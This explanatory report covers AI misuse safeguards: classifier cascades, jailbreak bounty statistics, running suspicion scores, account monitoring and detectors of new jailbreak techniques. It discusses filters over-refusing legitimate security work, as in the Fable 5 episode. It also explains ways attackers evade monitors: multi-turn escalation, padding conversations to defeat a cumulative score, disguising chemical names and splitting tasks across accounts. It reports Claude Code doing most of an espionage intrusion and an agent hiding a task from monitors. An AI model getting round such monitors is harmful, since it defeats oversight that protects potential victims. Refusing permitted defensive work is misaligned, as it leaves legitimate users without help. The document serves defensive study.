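Blocking one answer is the easiest response to justify. In the example, the filter wrongly blocks one harmless exchange in a thousand, and most of those users lose little more than an answer. OpenAI reduces the harm further by letting people blocked by GPT-5.6's filters in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, retry with a less capable model. It says its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, and acknowledges that this can hinder legitimate users.

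Human review is harder to justify on a single flag. At five minutes each, the 10,095 flagged exchanges would take about 840 hours to read, and the reviewers would find one real attack for every nine hours of work. They may also start to dismiss flags by habit. Adding the second check from the cascade above would leave about 190 exchanges, or 16 hours of reading, if the two checks make independent errors.

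Banning accounts on a single flag would be a serious mistake. It would ban users over about 105 harmless exchanges for each harmful one, and a user's risk of a false flag grows with use. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, someone who has 1,000 harmless exchanges has a 63% chance of at least one flag. A chemist whose harmless questions trigger the filter 1% of the time reaches the same risk after 100 questions.

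Network security has the same dilemma. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is costly when few users are attackers, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes policies that wait before responding. OpenAI also acts on accounts gradually. Those that reach a risk threshold may go to further automated review and sometimes to a person, and the company can add monitoring or stricter blocking before it considers a ban. It still calls account enforcement "a coarse tool" because some of the people it affects will be doing useful defensive work.

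### Anthropic's production system

Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade saved less computation than its design might suggest. It used 5.4 times less than their earlier exchange classifier, but a newer, more efficient text classifier would have given a threefold saving without any cascade. The smaller classifier used a third as much computation as the larger one but processed everything, so it accounted for about 77% of the cascade's computation.

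Their production system replaces that smaller classifier with a probe. If running the larger classifier on every exchange takes 1 unit of computation, the first cascade took about 0.43 units, with 0.33 for the smaller classifier and 0.10 for the tenth of traffic it escalated. The probe takes almost no computation and escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so the production system takes about 0.055 units, an eighth as much as the first cascade. The production system uses about 40 times less computation than the original exchange classifier.

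When the probe escalates an exchange, the larger text classifier reads it, and the system combines their raw scores:

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

This differs from an ordinary cascade, where the careful filter alone makes the final decision. Suppose a disguised answer gets a score of 4 from the probe and −3 from the text classifier. The classifier alone would put the probability of harm at 5%. The combined score is 0.85, or 70%, so the system can still block the answer if its threshold is low enough, even though the attacker fooled the text classifier. But the probe's false alarms also raise the combined score, and the classifier needs a strongly negative score to offset them. Anything the probe fails to escalate still gets through.

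Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 as a "shadow deployment", a trial alongside the existing safeguards. It flagged 0.05% of queries, more than the 0.036% that the first cascade refused. On the 10 million exchanges in the earlier example, 0.05% would be 5,000 flags. If only 100 exchanges were harmful and the system caught all of them, 98% of its flags would be false. That is acceptable for blocking single answers, but a flag would be a poor basis for banning anyone.

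### One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, a strategy that worked on more than five of the eight questions. They had found five in 569,000 attempts on the first cascade. Cunningham and colleagues describe the production system as the most robust they evaluated. It has the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, but a single vulnerability is very little evidence about the true rate.

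If vulnerabilities turn up rarely and independently, the number found in a test follows a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each count when the expected number is $\lambda$. The upper end of a 95% interval is the $\lambda$ at which finding one or none would happen only 2.5% of the time:

$$e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda)=0.025\quad\Rightarrow\quad\lambda\approx5.57$$

The lower end is about 0.025, the $\lambda$ at which there would be only a 2.5% chance of finding at least one. Dividing both ends by the number of attempts gives the range of rates that fit the result. The same method gives the other rows.

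| System | Vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.0100 to 0.0320 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0011 to 0.0320 |
| First cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0029 to 0.0205 |
| Production system | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.0281 |

The production system's interval contains the first cascade's entire interval, so its true rate could be far lower than the cascade's or several times higher. If the two systems were equally hard to break, a split at least this favourable to the production system would occur about half the time. Even in the comparison with the oldest system, which had 13 vulnerabilities, chance alone would produce such a split about 15% of the time. The results are consistent with Anthropic having cut the cost drastically without losing robustness,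 which would be a considerable achievement, but they can't establish that robustness improved.

The way the researchers counted attempts adds some uncertainty. To exclude people using the free access for other purposes, they counted only users whose queries the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time. The denominator therefore depends partly on how often each system refuses. The two cascades at least faced the same revised test, with a top reward of $35,000 and four new questions, although they guarded different models.

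No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak, one that worked on all eight questions, for either cascade. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the first cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. Bounty participants had missed these in 569,000 attempts, so finding none in about a third as many attempts on the production system is only weak evidence that none exists.

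### Looking for the subject first

OpenAI uses a cascade for biology too, but its fast filter screens for a subject rather than an attack. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), topic classifiers check every conversation for content related to biological and chemical risks or to cybersecurity. Some of these classifiers read the model's activations. If any classifier flags the content, it goes to a "safety reasoner", a language model that compares the answer with a written classification of threats and blocks it if it falls into a high-risk category. The design uses both arrangements, reducing misses by letting any topic classifier escalate and reducing false alarms by letting only the reasoner block.

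For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that look in the model's activations for signs that it is about to produce harmful content. When they find any, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it or let it continue.

Recognising biology is easier than recognising an attack, and it doesn't require examples of jailbreaks. If a new disguise leaves the subject visible, the topic classifiers will still escalate the exchange. But a disguise that hides the subject, for example by replacing the names of chemicals with those of groceries, can keep the exchange from reaching the reasoner. Topic classifiers that use the model's activations should help, because the model has to infer which chemicals the groceries stand for.

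The disadvantage is that the topic filter also sends a biology student's homework to the reasoner. Suppose 2% of the 10 million exchanges concern biology, including all 100 harmful ones. The filter narrows the search to 200,000 exchanges but doesn't separate the attacker from the student. If the reasoner wrongly blocks 1% of harmless biology exchanges, it produces about 2,000 false alarms, all for people asking about biology. Anthropic's probe is meant to make part of that distinction before the compute-heavy check begins.

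SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested how OpenAI's model and filters performed together. GPT-6 Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. They also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. OpenAI may have built a better detector, or it may mainly have chosen a stricter threshold, and one pair of rates for each model isn't enough to tell which. The 4.7% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%, because SecureBio used test requests about biology and Anthropic measured all its traffic.

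OpenAI uses the same two-tier design for cybersecurity, and its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol there show more clearly what the filters add to the model's refusals. With the filters not blocking anything, the best universal jailbreak from an automated search let the model complete 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks, almost the same as without a jailbreak. With blocking switched on, the success rate was 10.0%. OpenAI then made further changes that reduced it to zero for that attack, but this is little evidence of how well the system would stop other attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its own testing, often within hours. Its testers had an advantage over ordinary attackers because they could read the safety reasoner's reasoning and the exact wording of its rules. OpenAI worked to fix the reported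 jailbreaks, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

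## Inferring intent from conversations and accounts

A filter that reads one exchange can establish what a user asked for and what the model answered. In cybersecurity, it often can't establish the user's intent, because a company's engineer and a criminal may need the same answer. An engineer who has just patched a flaw wants a script that triggers it, to confirm that the patch works. The same script could start an attack on a computer without the patch. In June 2026 a dispute over this kind of request took one of the most capable public models offline for nearly three weeks.

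### A request to fix some code

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and gave a small group of trusted organisations Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Within days, researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's filters. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, describes their method in the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Anthropic had sent her the report and asked for her opinion. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the patches.

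The government didn't publish its order or its reasons, as the law and policy journal Just Security pointed out, so its side comes mostly from unnamed officials. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which draws on Politico and Reuters, reported that Amazon's chief executive took his concerns to the White House on June 11, and that officials then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. One of them called the restrictions "a last resort". *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that a senior official also accused the company of "recklessness" in its response. The underlying worry, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, was that if American researchers could get past the safeguards,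 foreign adversaries could too.

On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

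Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) accepts that the researchers had bypassed a filter but calls the case borderline. Fable 5 had identified several flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Every model that Anthropic tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Moussouris denied that this was a bypass at all. She argued that defenders find, fix and test flaws this way every day, and that removing the ability would make the model worse at defence. More than a hundred security experts asked the government to withdraw the order, according to the technology site Techzine.

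Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in calling the problem minor, but Moussouris told The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). The critics' best evidence is the comparison with weaker models, which suggests that the reported technique gave an attacker nothing new. The comparison doesn't show what a determined attacker might get from Fable 5 by using the technique on harder targets, which is closer to what seems to have worried officials. The two sides disagreed mainly about who would ask for the text that Fable 5 had produced and why, so a better classifier of that text couldn't have settled the dispute.

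The government lifted the controls on June 30. The official in charge of export controls later told a House committee that the decision to impose them had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledges that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and that blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It gives no figure for the increase, so outsiders can't judge whether the change was worthwhile. Security workers had complained at launch that Fable 5 wouldn't do basic defensive tasks, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic describes the work in the Amazon report as routine defence. If that is right, the new classifier will usually be stopping defenders even when it correctly recognises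 the technique.

### Why single messages mislead

Earlier and later messages may reveal what a user is trying to do. They also give an attacker more room, because a request that fails in one message may succeed over several. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, measured both situations for Cisco, the network equipment company. They tested 15 closed models from five developers with 30,090 single prompts, 2,006 for each model, and with 6,986 attacks in conversations where the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. The attack success rates for seven of the models show how much the two tests differed:

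| Model | Single prompts | Attacks over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast had about the same single-prompt score, but over several turns Grok failed eleven times as often. Switching on Grok's reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before answering, roughly halved its multi-turn failure rate to 43.5%.

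All three of Amazon's Nova models resisted attacks better over several turns than in single prompts, so longer conversations don't always favour the attacker. A model that can read the earlier messages has more evidence of where the conversation is heading, which might explain the result. But the study used different attacks in the two tests, so the single prompts may simply have hit a weakness particular to the Nova family. Conley and Chang present their results as a comparison of models and don't claim that the extra turns caused the differences. The multi-turn rates are also per attack, and conversations averaged nearly five attacks each, so the share of conversations with at least one successful attack could be higher.

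The researchers tested the models without the filters a finished product would have. The study therefore shows what those filters have to deal with, not how often attackers beat a complete system. The approaches it covers include gradual escalation, rephrasing after a refusal, and asking for the information in pieces. In all of these, the message that finally gets the harmful answer may look milder than the one the model refused, and a filter that checks only that message lacks the evidence in the earlier ones.

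### Adding up weak evidence

An operator can keep that evidence with a running suspicion score. The filter gives each message a number $e_t$ for how suspicious it is. The system adds this to the score, subtracts a fixed allowance $k$ for the mild suspicion that ordinary messages arouse, and never lets the total fall below zero:

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+e_t-k),\qquad S_0=0$$

It raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. Statisticians call this a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, and developed it in the 1950s to detect small but persistent faults in factory output.

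In this invented example, the allowance is 0.4 and the threshold is 3. One user sends five mildly suspicious messages, and the other asks a single odd question in an otherwise ordinary conversation.

| Message | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent user, evidence | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Persistent user, running score | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Ordinary user, evidence | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
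| Ordinary user, running score | 0 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Each of the first user's messages adds a net 0.6, and the fifth sets off the alarm. A filter that scored each message separately against the same threshold would have flagged none of them, and it would have given the highest score of the ten messages to the ordinary user's odd question.

The floor at zero stops people from building up credit. Without it, an attacker could bring the score down to −40 with a hundred innocuous messages, then send 71 suspicious ones before the 72nd set off the alarm.

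An attacker can still exploit the allowance by padding the conversation with innocuous messages. If one follows each suspicious message, the score rises by only 0.2 per pair, and the alarm goes off at the thirteenth suspicious message instead of the fifth. With two after each suspicious message, the score drops back to zero every time and the alarm never goes off. A smaller allowance would catch the padding but would also catch more honest users. Even at 0.4, an honest security engineer whose messages each carry evidence of 0.5 will set off the alarm at the thirtieth message.

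How much the alarm proves depends on how the score is defined. One sensible choice is to define the net evidence from each message as the natural logarithm of how many times likelier an attacker is to send it than an honest user is. A total score of 3 then means that an attacker is $e^3$, or about 20, times likelier than an honest user to produce the whole conversation. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, that score raises the chance of an attack to only about one in 5,000. At 0.6 per message, it would take 20 messages to make an attack more likely than not. This calculation also assumes that the filter's errors are independent, but a filter that misunderstands an engineer's project will probably misjudge every message about it.

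### Reading the pieces together

A running score doesn't help if no single piece of a harmful task looks suspicious. The monitor then has to read the whole conversation and infer what the pieces are for. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested this on 583 harmless tasks and 582 harmful ones that earlier researchers had split into harmless-looking requests, usually about seven per task. A language model played an AI agent carrying out the requests and also made up the output of the agent's tools. The monitors, also language models, scored how suspicious each conversation looked as it unfolded.

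The researchers allowed each monitor to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations. They also recorded whether its first flag came at the right time, which they defined as between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. These are the results for three monitors built on the same model:

| What the monitor reads and judges | Harmful tasks flagged | First flag at the right time |
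|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole conversation, for the purpose of the tasks together | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The whole conversation, for what the agent is doing now | 94.3% | 43.3% |

The top and bottom rows give the fairest comparison, because both monitors judge the agent's actions and differ mainly in how much context they can read. The extra context reduced the share of missed tasks from 21.6% to 5.7%.

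Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. An early flag on a task that really is harmful seems useful if it leads to a closer check. But if a flag ends the conversation, the system has acted on a guess, and Pramod and colleagues found that the early flags often fell on preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

They also built versions of the harmful conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. With most of the models tried, monitors that judged actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these versions. Pramod and colleagues count such flags as false alarms, because the agent did nothing wrong. A developer deciding what to do about the account might see them differently, since asking for help with a crime reveals something about the user's intentions even if the model declines.

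The detection rates are less impressive than they look, because at a 10% false-positive rate, false alarms would far outnumber the few real attacks. The conversations were also artificial, and nobody revised the attacks to get past the monitors.

A running score can still be useful when a monitor has longer context. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over several code submissions. Monitors that were just given more history missed the task, and only one that tracked how suspicion built up caught it.

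### From conversations to accounts

An attacker can also start a new conversation. If the persistent user above had sent the five messages in five separate conversations, each would have ended with a score of 0.6. Keeping one score for the whole account would trigger the alarm again, but the attacker could avoid this by using five accounts. The operator would then have to work out which accounts belong together, for example from a shared payment card or network address. These links are uncertain. A whole university may use one network address, and a pooled score would treat its students as one user.

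Repeated probing is easier to recognise than a slow build-up, because someone searching for a gap in a filter usually triggers it many times first. If the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of an ordinary user's exchanges and the errors are independent, the chance of five or more flags in 200 exchanges is about two in a million, so an account with that many deserves attention. At the 1% rate assumed earlier for a chemist, the chance is about 5%. Counting flags is therefore much less reliable for people in the professions whose work most resembles an attack.

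### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-documented case of detection by patterns of use is an espionage campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. MITRE, the non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, more cautiously describes the group as having a "likely China nexus". According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers built software around Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and aimed it at about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies.

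The software broke each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as scanning for weaknesses or checking whether a password worked. The operators also told Claude that they worked for real cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. A filter checking one request at a time would have found what looked like a routine security task with a plausible reason.

Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025. It says the sustained nature of the activity eventually triggered detection, but does not identify the detector or say how long the campaign had been running. Investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation's extent, banning accounts as they found them and notifying the affected organisations.

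They also found that the account activity was too fast for people to have done by hand. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, at several per second. The attackers gave Claude far more data than it wrote back, which suggested that it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a reader. Anthropic uses these patterns as evidence that the AI did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, but doesn't say that they raised the alarm. Speed alone would be a poor test, since legitimate automated programs also send rapid requests.

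Account monitoring detected an attack that had passed as a series of ordinary requests, but only after there was enough activity to show a pattern. The attackers used that time to break in, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded before Anthropic stopped the campaign.

### Which signals mark a dangerous account

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three components: the threat the user posed, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Security teams more often multiply such factors, so a zero in any one makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues added them because they wanted partial evidence to still count, such as when someone has built working malware but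 has no known victim.

The number of hacking techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk, at 0.27. GTG-1002 got the maximum risk score of 100 but used 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts. Using a coding agent wasn't distinctive either, because 80% of the banned users did. A better sign of risk was using the model to move between computers inside a network the attacker had already entered. The 54 accounts that did this averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. GTG-1002 stood out because its software linked the stages of an attack and ran them with little human involvement.

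These comparisons cover only people whom Anthropic had already judged malicious. They may help investigators decide which attacker to pursue first, but they can't show how well the same signals separate attackers from honest users. For example, a penetration tester with the owner's permission also moves between computers inside a network, and may well use software that links the steps together.

The signs that made GTG-1002 unusual are also becoming more common. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that every class of attacker the company investigated had adopted the same way of working, helped by publicly available software. One group stole an API key, a code that lets software use a model on a customer's account, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An account's good record is misleading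 when somebody else has taken it over. A sudden change in the account's activity might reveal the theft, and Denning's 1987 user profiles were meant to catch this kind of anomaly.

### Verified access for professionals

The GTG-1002 operators made some progress by claiming to be security professionals, because anyone can type such a claim and the model can't check it. A developer can check it outside the conversation and record the result on the account. Anthropic now blocks clearly prohibited activity, such as developing ransomware, on its most capable models. Riskier work that both attackers and defenders do goes through a Cyber Verification Program, so that defenders can continue it. Mythos 5 applies the same principle to a whole model, with fewer safeguards for a few selected organisations.

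Verification works by changing the base rate of attackers. Suppose that, among people asking for a certain kind of exploit, one in 100 members of the public and one in 10,000 verified professionals are attackers (both figures are invented). Evidence that multiplies the odds of an attack by 20 raises the chance to about 17% for the member of the public but only 0.2% for the professional. It can therefore be reasonable to block the member of the public and answer the professional, even if their conversations are the same.

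This makes verification a separate layer that adds information no classifier can get from the text, but it has its own errors. Someone who steals a key gets its owner's privileges, and a verified employee may be dishonest. Good researchers may fail the check because they work alone or have no employer to vouch for them. The June order also showed that a developer may know very little about its customers, since Anthropic had no reliable way to establish even their nationality quickly. The operator therefore still has to monitor verified accounts, probably with a higher threshold for ordinary security work and no exemption for things like ransomware.

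### The case against watching accounts

The simplest objection is that a banned attacker will open another account or move to another company's model. Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only GTG-1002's activity on Claude. The campaign's own software kept track of each attack, so the operators might have lost little by switching it to another model. Opening accounts in bulk also seems feasible. Techzine mentions an allegation that Alibaba amassed tens of thousands of illicit accounts to copy Claude's abilities. It also points out that people can run open models on their own computers without safeguards.

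Anthropic's main response is to share what it learns with other companies and the authorities, which makes moving to another model harder but not impossible. Monitoring is most useful when a model can do something that rival and open models can't. That advantage may be brief, as Moussouris expected many foreign and open models to match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months.

Privacy is a more fundamental objection. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions", and a monitor that links accounts and follows them for months is more intrusive than one that checks a single answer and keeps no record. A running score could reduce the intrusion, because the system can delete the messages and keep only one number per account. But when the score triggers an alarm, a reviewer can't tell from the number whether the account belongs to a penetration tester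 or a thief, and the user has nothing to contest. A workable compromise might be to start keeping text once the score passes a lower threshold, but the early messages, which may explain the project, would already have been deleted.

Deleting records also helps patient attackers. If the operator resets scores every 30 days, someone who sends two suspicious messages a month will never reach the threshold in the example above. But an attacker who has to work that slowly loses much of the benefit of using AI. GTG-1002 depended on speed, and limiting it to a few requests a month would have been nearly as effective as a ban.

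Wrongful bans are harder to defend, and the threat reports offer little help in estimating how common they are, because they describe accounts that Anthropic had concluded were malicious. A ban can also harm the victim of a crime, as when a thief uses a company's stolen key and the developer closes the company's whole account. The additive risk score could also lead to wrongful bans. Guru and colleagues give the example of an inexperienced user who accidentally produces a working, self-spreading exploit while experimenting with a coding agent. They want the score to flag this person despite the lack of bad intent, so that the developer can add safeguards. A high score in such a case would justify blocking the exploit and looking at the account, but not closing the account.

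## Recognising an attack technique that is new

A filter's detection rate is measured on the attacks its developers tested, and it may drop sharply if attackers adopt a technique that wasn't among them. The filter's records won't show the drop, because it records a missed attack as a harmless prompt. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, notes that a classifier whose accuracy falls from 95% to 80% gives no error signal until somebody labels its mistakes, which may take days or weeks.

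Defenders would therefore like to know when a new technique appears, whether or not the prompt is harmful. On the newspaper's crossword chatbot, a reader who falsely claims to be on the staff to get the solution is using an old technique for a forbidden purpose. A reader who invents an elaborate role-play to get a permitted hint is using a new technique for a harmless one. A filter for harm should stop only the first reader, while a detector of new techniques should flag only the second. An alarm about the role-play would mean that the filter's test results may not apply to similar prompts, not that anyone had obtained the solution.

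### Ten months of dated jailbreaks

To measure how quickly filters go out of date, researchers need dated attacks. Piet and colleagues built a dataset, JailbreaksOverTime, of about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts come from logged conversations with a public chatbot. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from internet forums, and the researchers relabelled these by hand because the existing labels were often wrong.

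The other 3,000 come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreak templates and voted on them. A template is the reusable part of a jailbreak, with a blank for the harmful request. The researchers recovered 76 usable templates from 188 archived copies of the site. They then simulated ten attackers a day, each equally likely to be a novice, who favours templates with many votes, or an experienced user, who favours those gaining votes fastest. If a template had no harmful request, the researchers added one that appeared nowhere else in the dataset, so that a detector couldn't succeed by memorising the requests.

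The timeline is therefore partly a reconstruction. Each website template appears about 40 times on average, and some of the change over the ten months is one known template losing popularity to another. The filters would probably have performed worse on a dataset with more new ideas.

The fixed filter whose misses rose from 0.2% to 5.5% was a language model with 3 billion parameters, trained on the first month of this data. At a threshold that flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts, it detected 95.8% of jailbreaks over the later months and 94.5% in the last month.

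### A filter that labels its own training data

Having people label each week's prompts to retrain the filter is far too expensive for a large service, so Piet and colleagues used the filter's own labels. People labelled only the first month of prompts. Each week after that, the current version classified the new prompts, and the researchers added them to the training set as if every label were correct. They then trained the next version on everything collected so far.

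| | Detection rate at 1% false positives | Detection rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once, on the first month | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

A filter can learn from its own labels as long as attacks change in small steps. Suppose a jailbreak template goes through five versions, and a filter trained on one version can recognise the next but not the one after that. After training on version 1, the filter labels version 2 correctly, and retraining on that label prepares it for version 3. But if version 5 arrived straight after version 1, the filter would label it harmless, and retraining would teach it that such prompts are harmless.

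Self-training also needs enough human labels at the start. With only one week of them, the self-trained filter detected 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate, slightly less than the 98.0% for a filter that was never retrained. When people labelled all the later data too, it detected 99.8%, so the filter's own labels were the problem. Retraining on only the half of the data that the filter was least sure about also did slightly worse than not retraining, at 97.8%. Piet and colleagues ran each variation only once, so differences of half a point may be noise.

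An attacker who knew about the retraining might gradually train the filter to accept a new technique, as a slow intruder can with a network monitor that updates its own record of normal traffic. The study doesn't test this.

### Trying the template on other requests

Piet and colleagues also built a detector that doesn't learn from attacks at all, which they call active monitoring. It works in three steps:

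1. A moderation program checks the model's answer. If the answer is harmless, the process stops, which saves the cost of the later steps on most traffic.
2. A language model separates the prompt into a template and a payload, and replaces the payload with a blank. In a separate test it did this correctly 95% of the time.
3. The monitor fills the blank with ten other harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm, and sends the results to a small model. It flags the template if the answers contain at least five kinds of harm.

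If $P$ is the template, $Q$ the set of ten requests, $M$ the small model and $c$ the moderation program's verdict on an answer, the score is

$$\text{score}(P)=\Big|\{\,c(M(P,q)):q\in Q\,\}\setminus\{\text{harmless}\}\Big|$$

The monitor counts kinds of harm rather than harmful answers, so only a reusable jailbreak should score high. A long prompt that works for only one request may lead the small model to ignore each new request and answer the original one again. Ten tries then give ten harmful answers but a score of 1, because they all involve the same kind of harm. If the template cannot overcome refusals, the model refuses the new requests and the score is close to 0.

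The monitor applies behaviour-based detection to the technique itself. It runs the template and observes the effect, much as a malware sandbox runs a suspicious program. It has no collection of old attacks to compare the template with. Its detection rate stayed constant over the ten months without retraining.

At a 1% false-positive rate, it detected 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had drawn a harmful answer and 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts. The second figure is lower mainly because the first step discards attempts that failed. Both figures are below the self-trained filter's 99.8%, but it outperformed that filter on two automated attacks that were absent from the dataset. In both attacks, a program searches for text that makes a model comply.

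| | AutoDAN | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts tested | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Prompts that drew a harmful answer | 77% | 74% |
| Of those, detected by active monitoring | 51% | 79% |
| Of those, detected by the self-trained filter | 10% | 14% |

These prompts come from only 32 and 24 pieces of attack text, each combined with 50 requests, so the exact percentages could easily change with a new sample. The gap between the two detectors is large enough that this probably doesn't matter.

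Most of the monitor's misses came from the second step, where the language model had trouble finding the template when part of the prompt was nonsense. The design also means that a disguised answer may look harmless to the moderation program, and that a template only a very capable model can follow won't work on the small model in the third step. The monitor is also designed to ignore single-purpose jailbreaks, although one of these can still do harm.

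On the 10 million exchanges in the earlier example, a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 100,000 false flags. Piet and colleagues therefore suggest using active monitoring to flag possible new threats for analysts, not to retrain a filter automatically. The most interesting cases for an analyst are probably those where the two detectors disagree. If a template works on many harmful requests but the filter lets it through, the technique may well be new to that filter. Of the jailbreaks that the self-trained filter missed, 57% drew a harmful answer, and active monitoring caught three-quarters of those.

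### Distance from each known technique

Active monitoring finds new techniques indirectly, by testing for harm. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) test for novelty directly: given a stream of attack prompts, they test whether any technique the defender has on file could have produced them. Their monitor, Persist-3, reads the guarded model's activations before the model answers.

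The monitor condenses each prompt's activations to 32 numbers and measures how far they lie from the average for each known technique, using the same kind of distance as Derya and Sunar's refusal fingerprint. $S_k(x)$ is the distance of prompt $x$ from the average for technique $k$.

A raw distance is hard to interpret, because prompts from some techniques vary much more than those from others. Persist-3 therefore compares it with the distances $R_{k,i}$ of $n_k$ prompts from the same technique, which the developers set aside for calibration. The result is a conformal p-value:

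$$p_k(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i:R_{k,i}\ge S_k(x)\}}{n_k+1}$$

If 4 of 99 calibration prompts are at least as far away as the new one, the p-value is 5/100, or 0.05. If the new prompt came from technique $k$, its distance would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so a p-value of 0.05 or less would occur at most 5% of the time. A small p-value is therefore evidence that the prompt did not come from that technique. The method does not require a mathematical description of how the distances are distributed, an advantage that *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) also mentions.

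This guarantee holds only on average over all the calibration samples a team might have drawn (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021, *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*). A team with an unlucky sample can get too many small p-values for as long as it uses that sample.

### From one prompt to an alarm

One small p-value can easily arise by chance, so Persist-3 combines several. It takes the negative logarithm of each p-value, which turns 1 into 0, 0.05 into about 3 and 0.01 into about 4.6. For prompts that really come from the technique, the average is about 1. The monitor averages this evidence over the last ten prompts, separately for each known technique:

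$$C_{k,t}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{r=t-9}^{t}-\log p_k(X_r)$$

It then takes the smallest of these averages, which belongs to the technique that best explains the recent prompts:

$$C_t=\min_k C_{k,t}$$

The monitor raises an alarm when $C_t$ is at or above a threshold $\tau$ for three prompts in a row. Since the three windows overlap, the decision depends only on the last 12 prompts.

The developers can't take the threshold from standard statistical tables. All the p-values for a technique depend on the same calibration sample, so they tend to be too small or too large together. Bates and colleagues showed that this dependence raises the false alarm rate of the usual test based on adding up logarithms of p-values from the intended 5% to 20.5% when there are three times as many new cases as calibration cases and both numbers are large.

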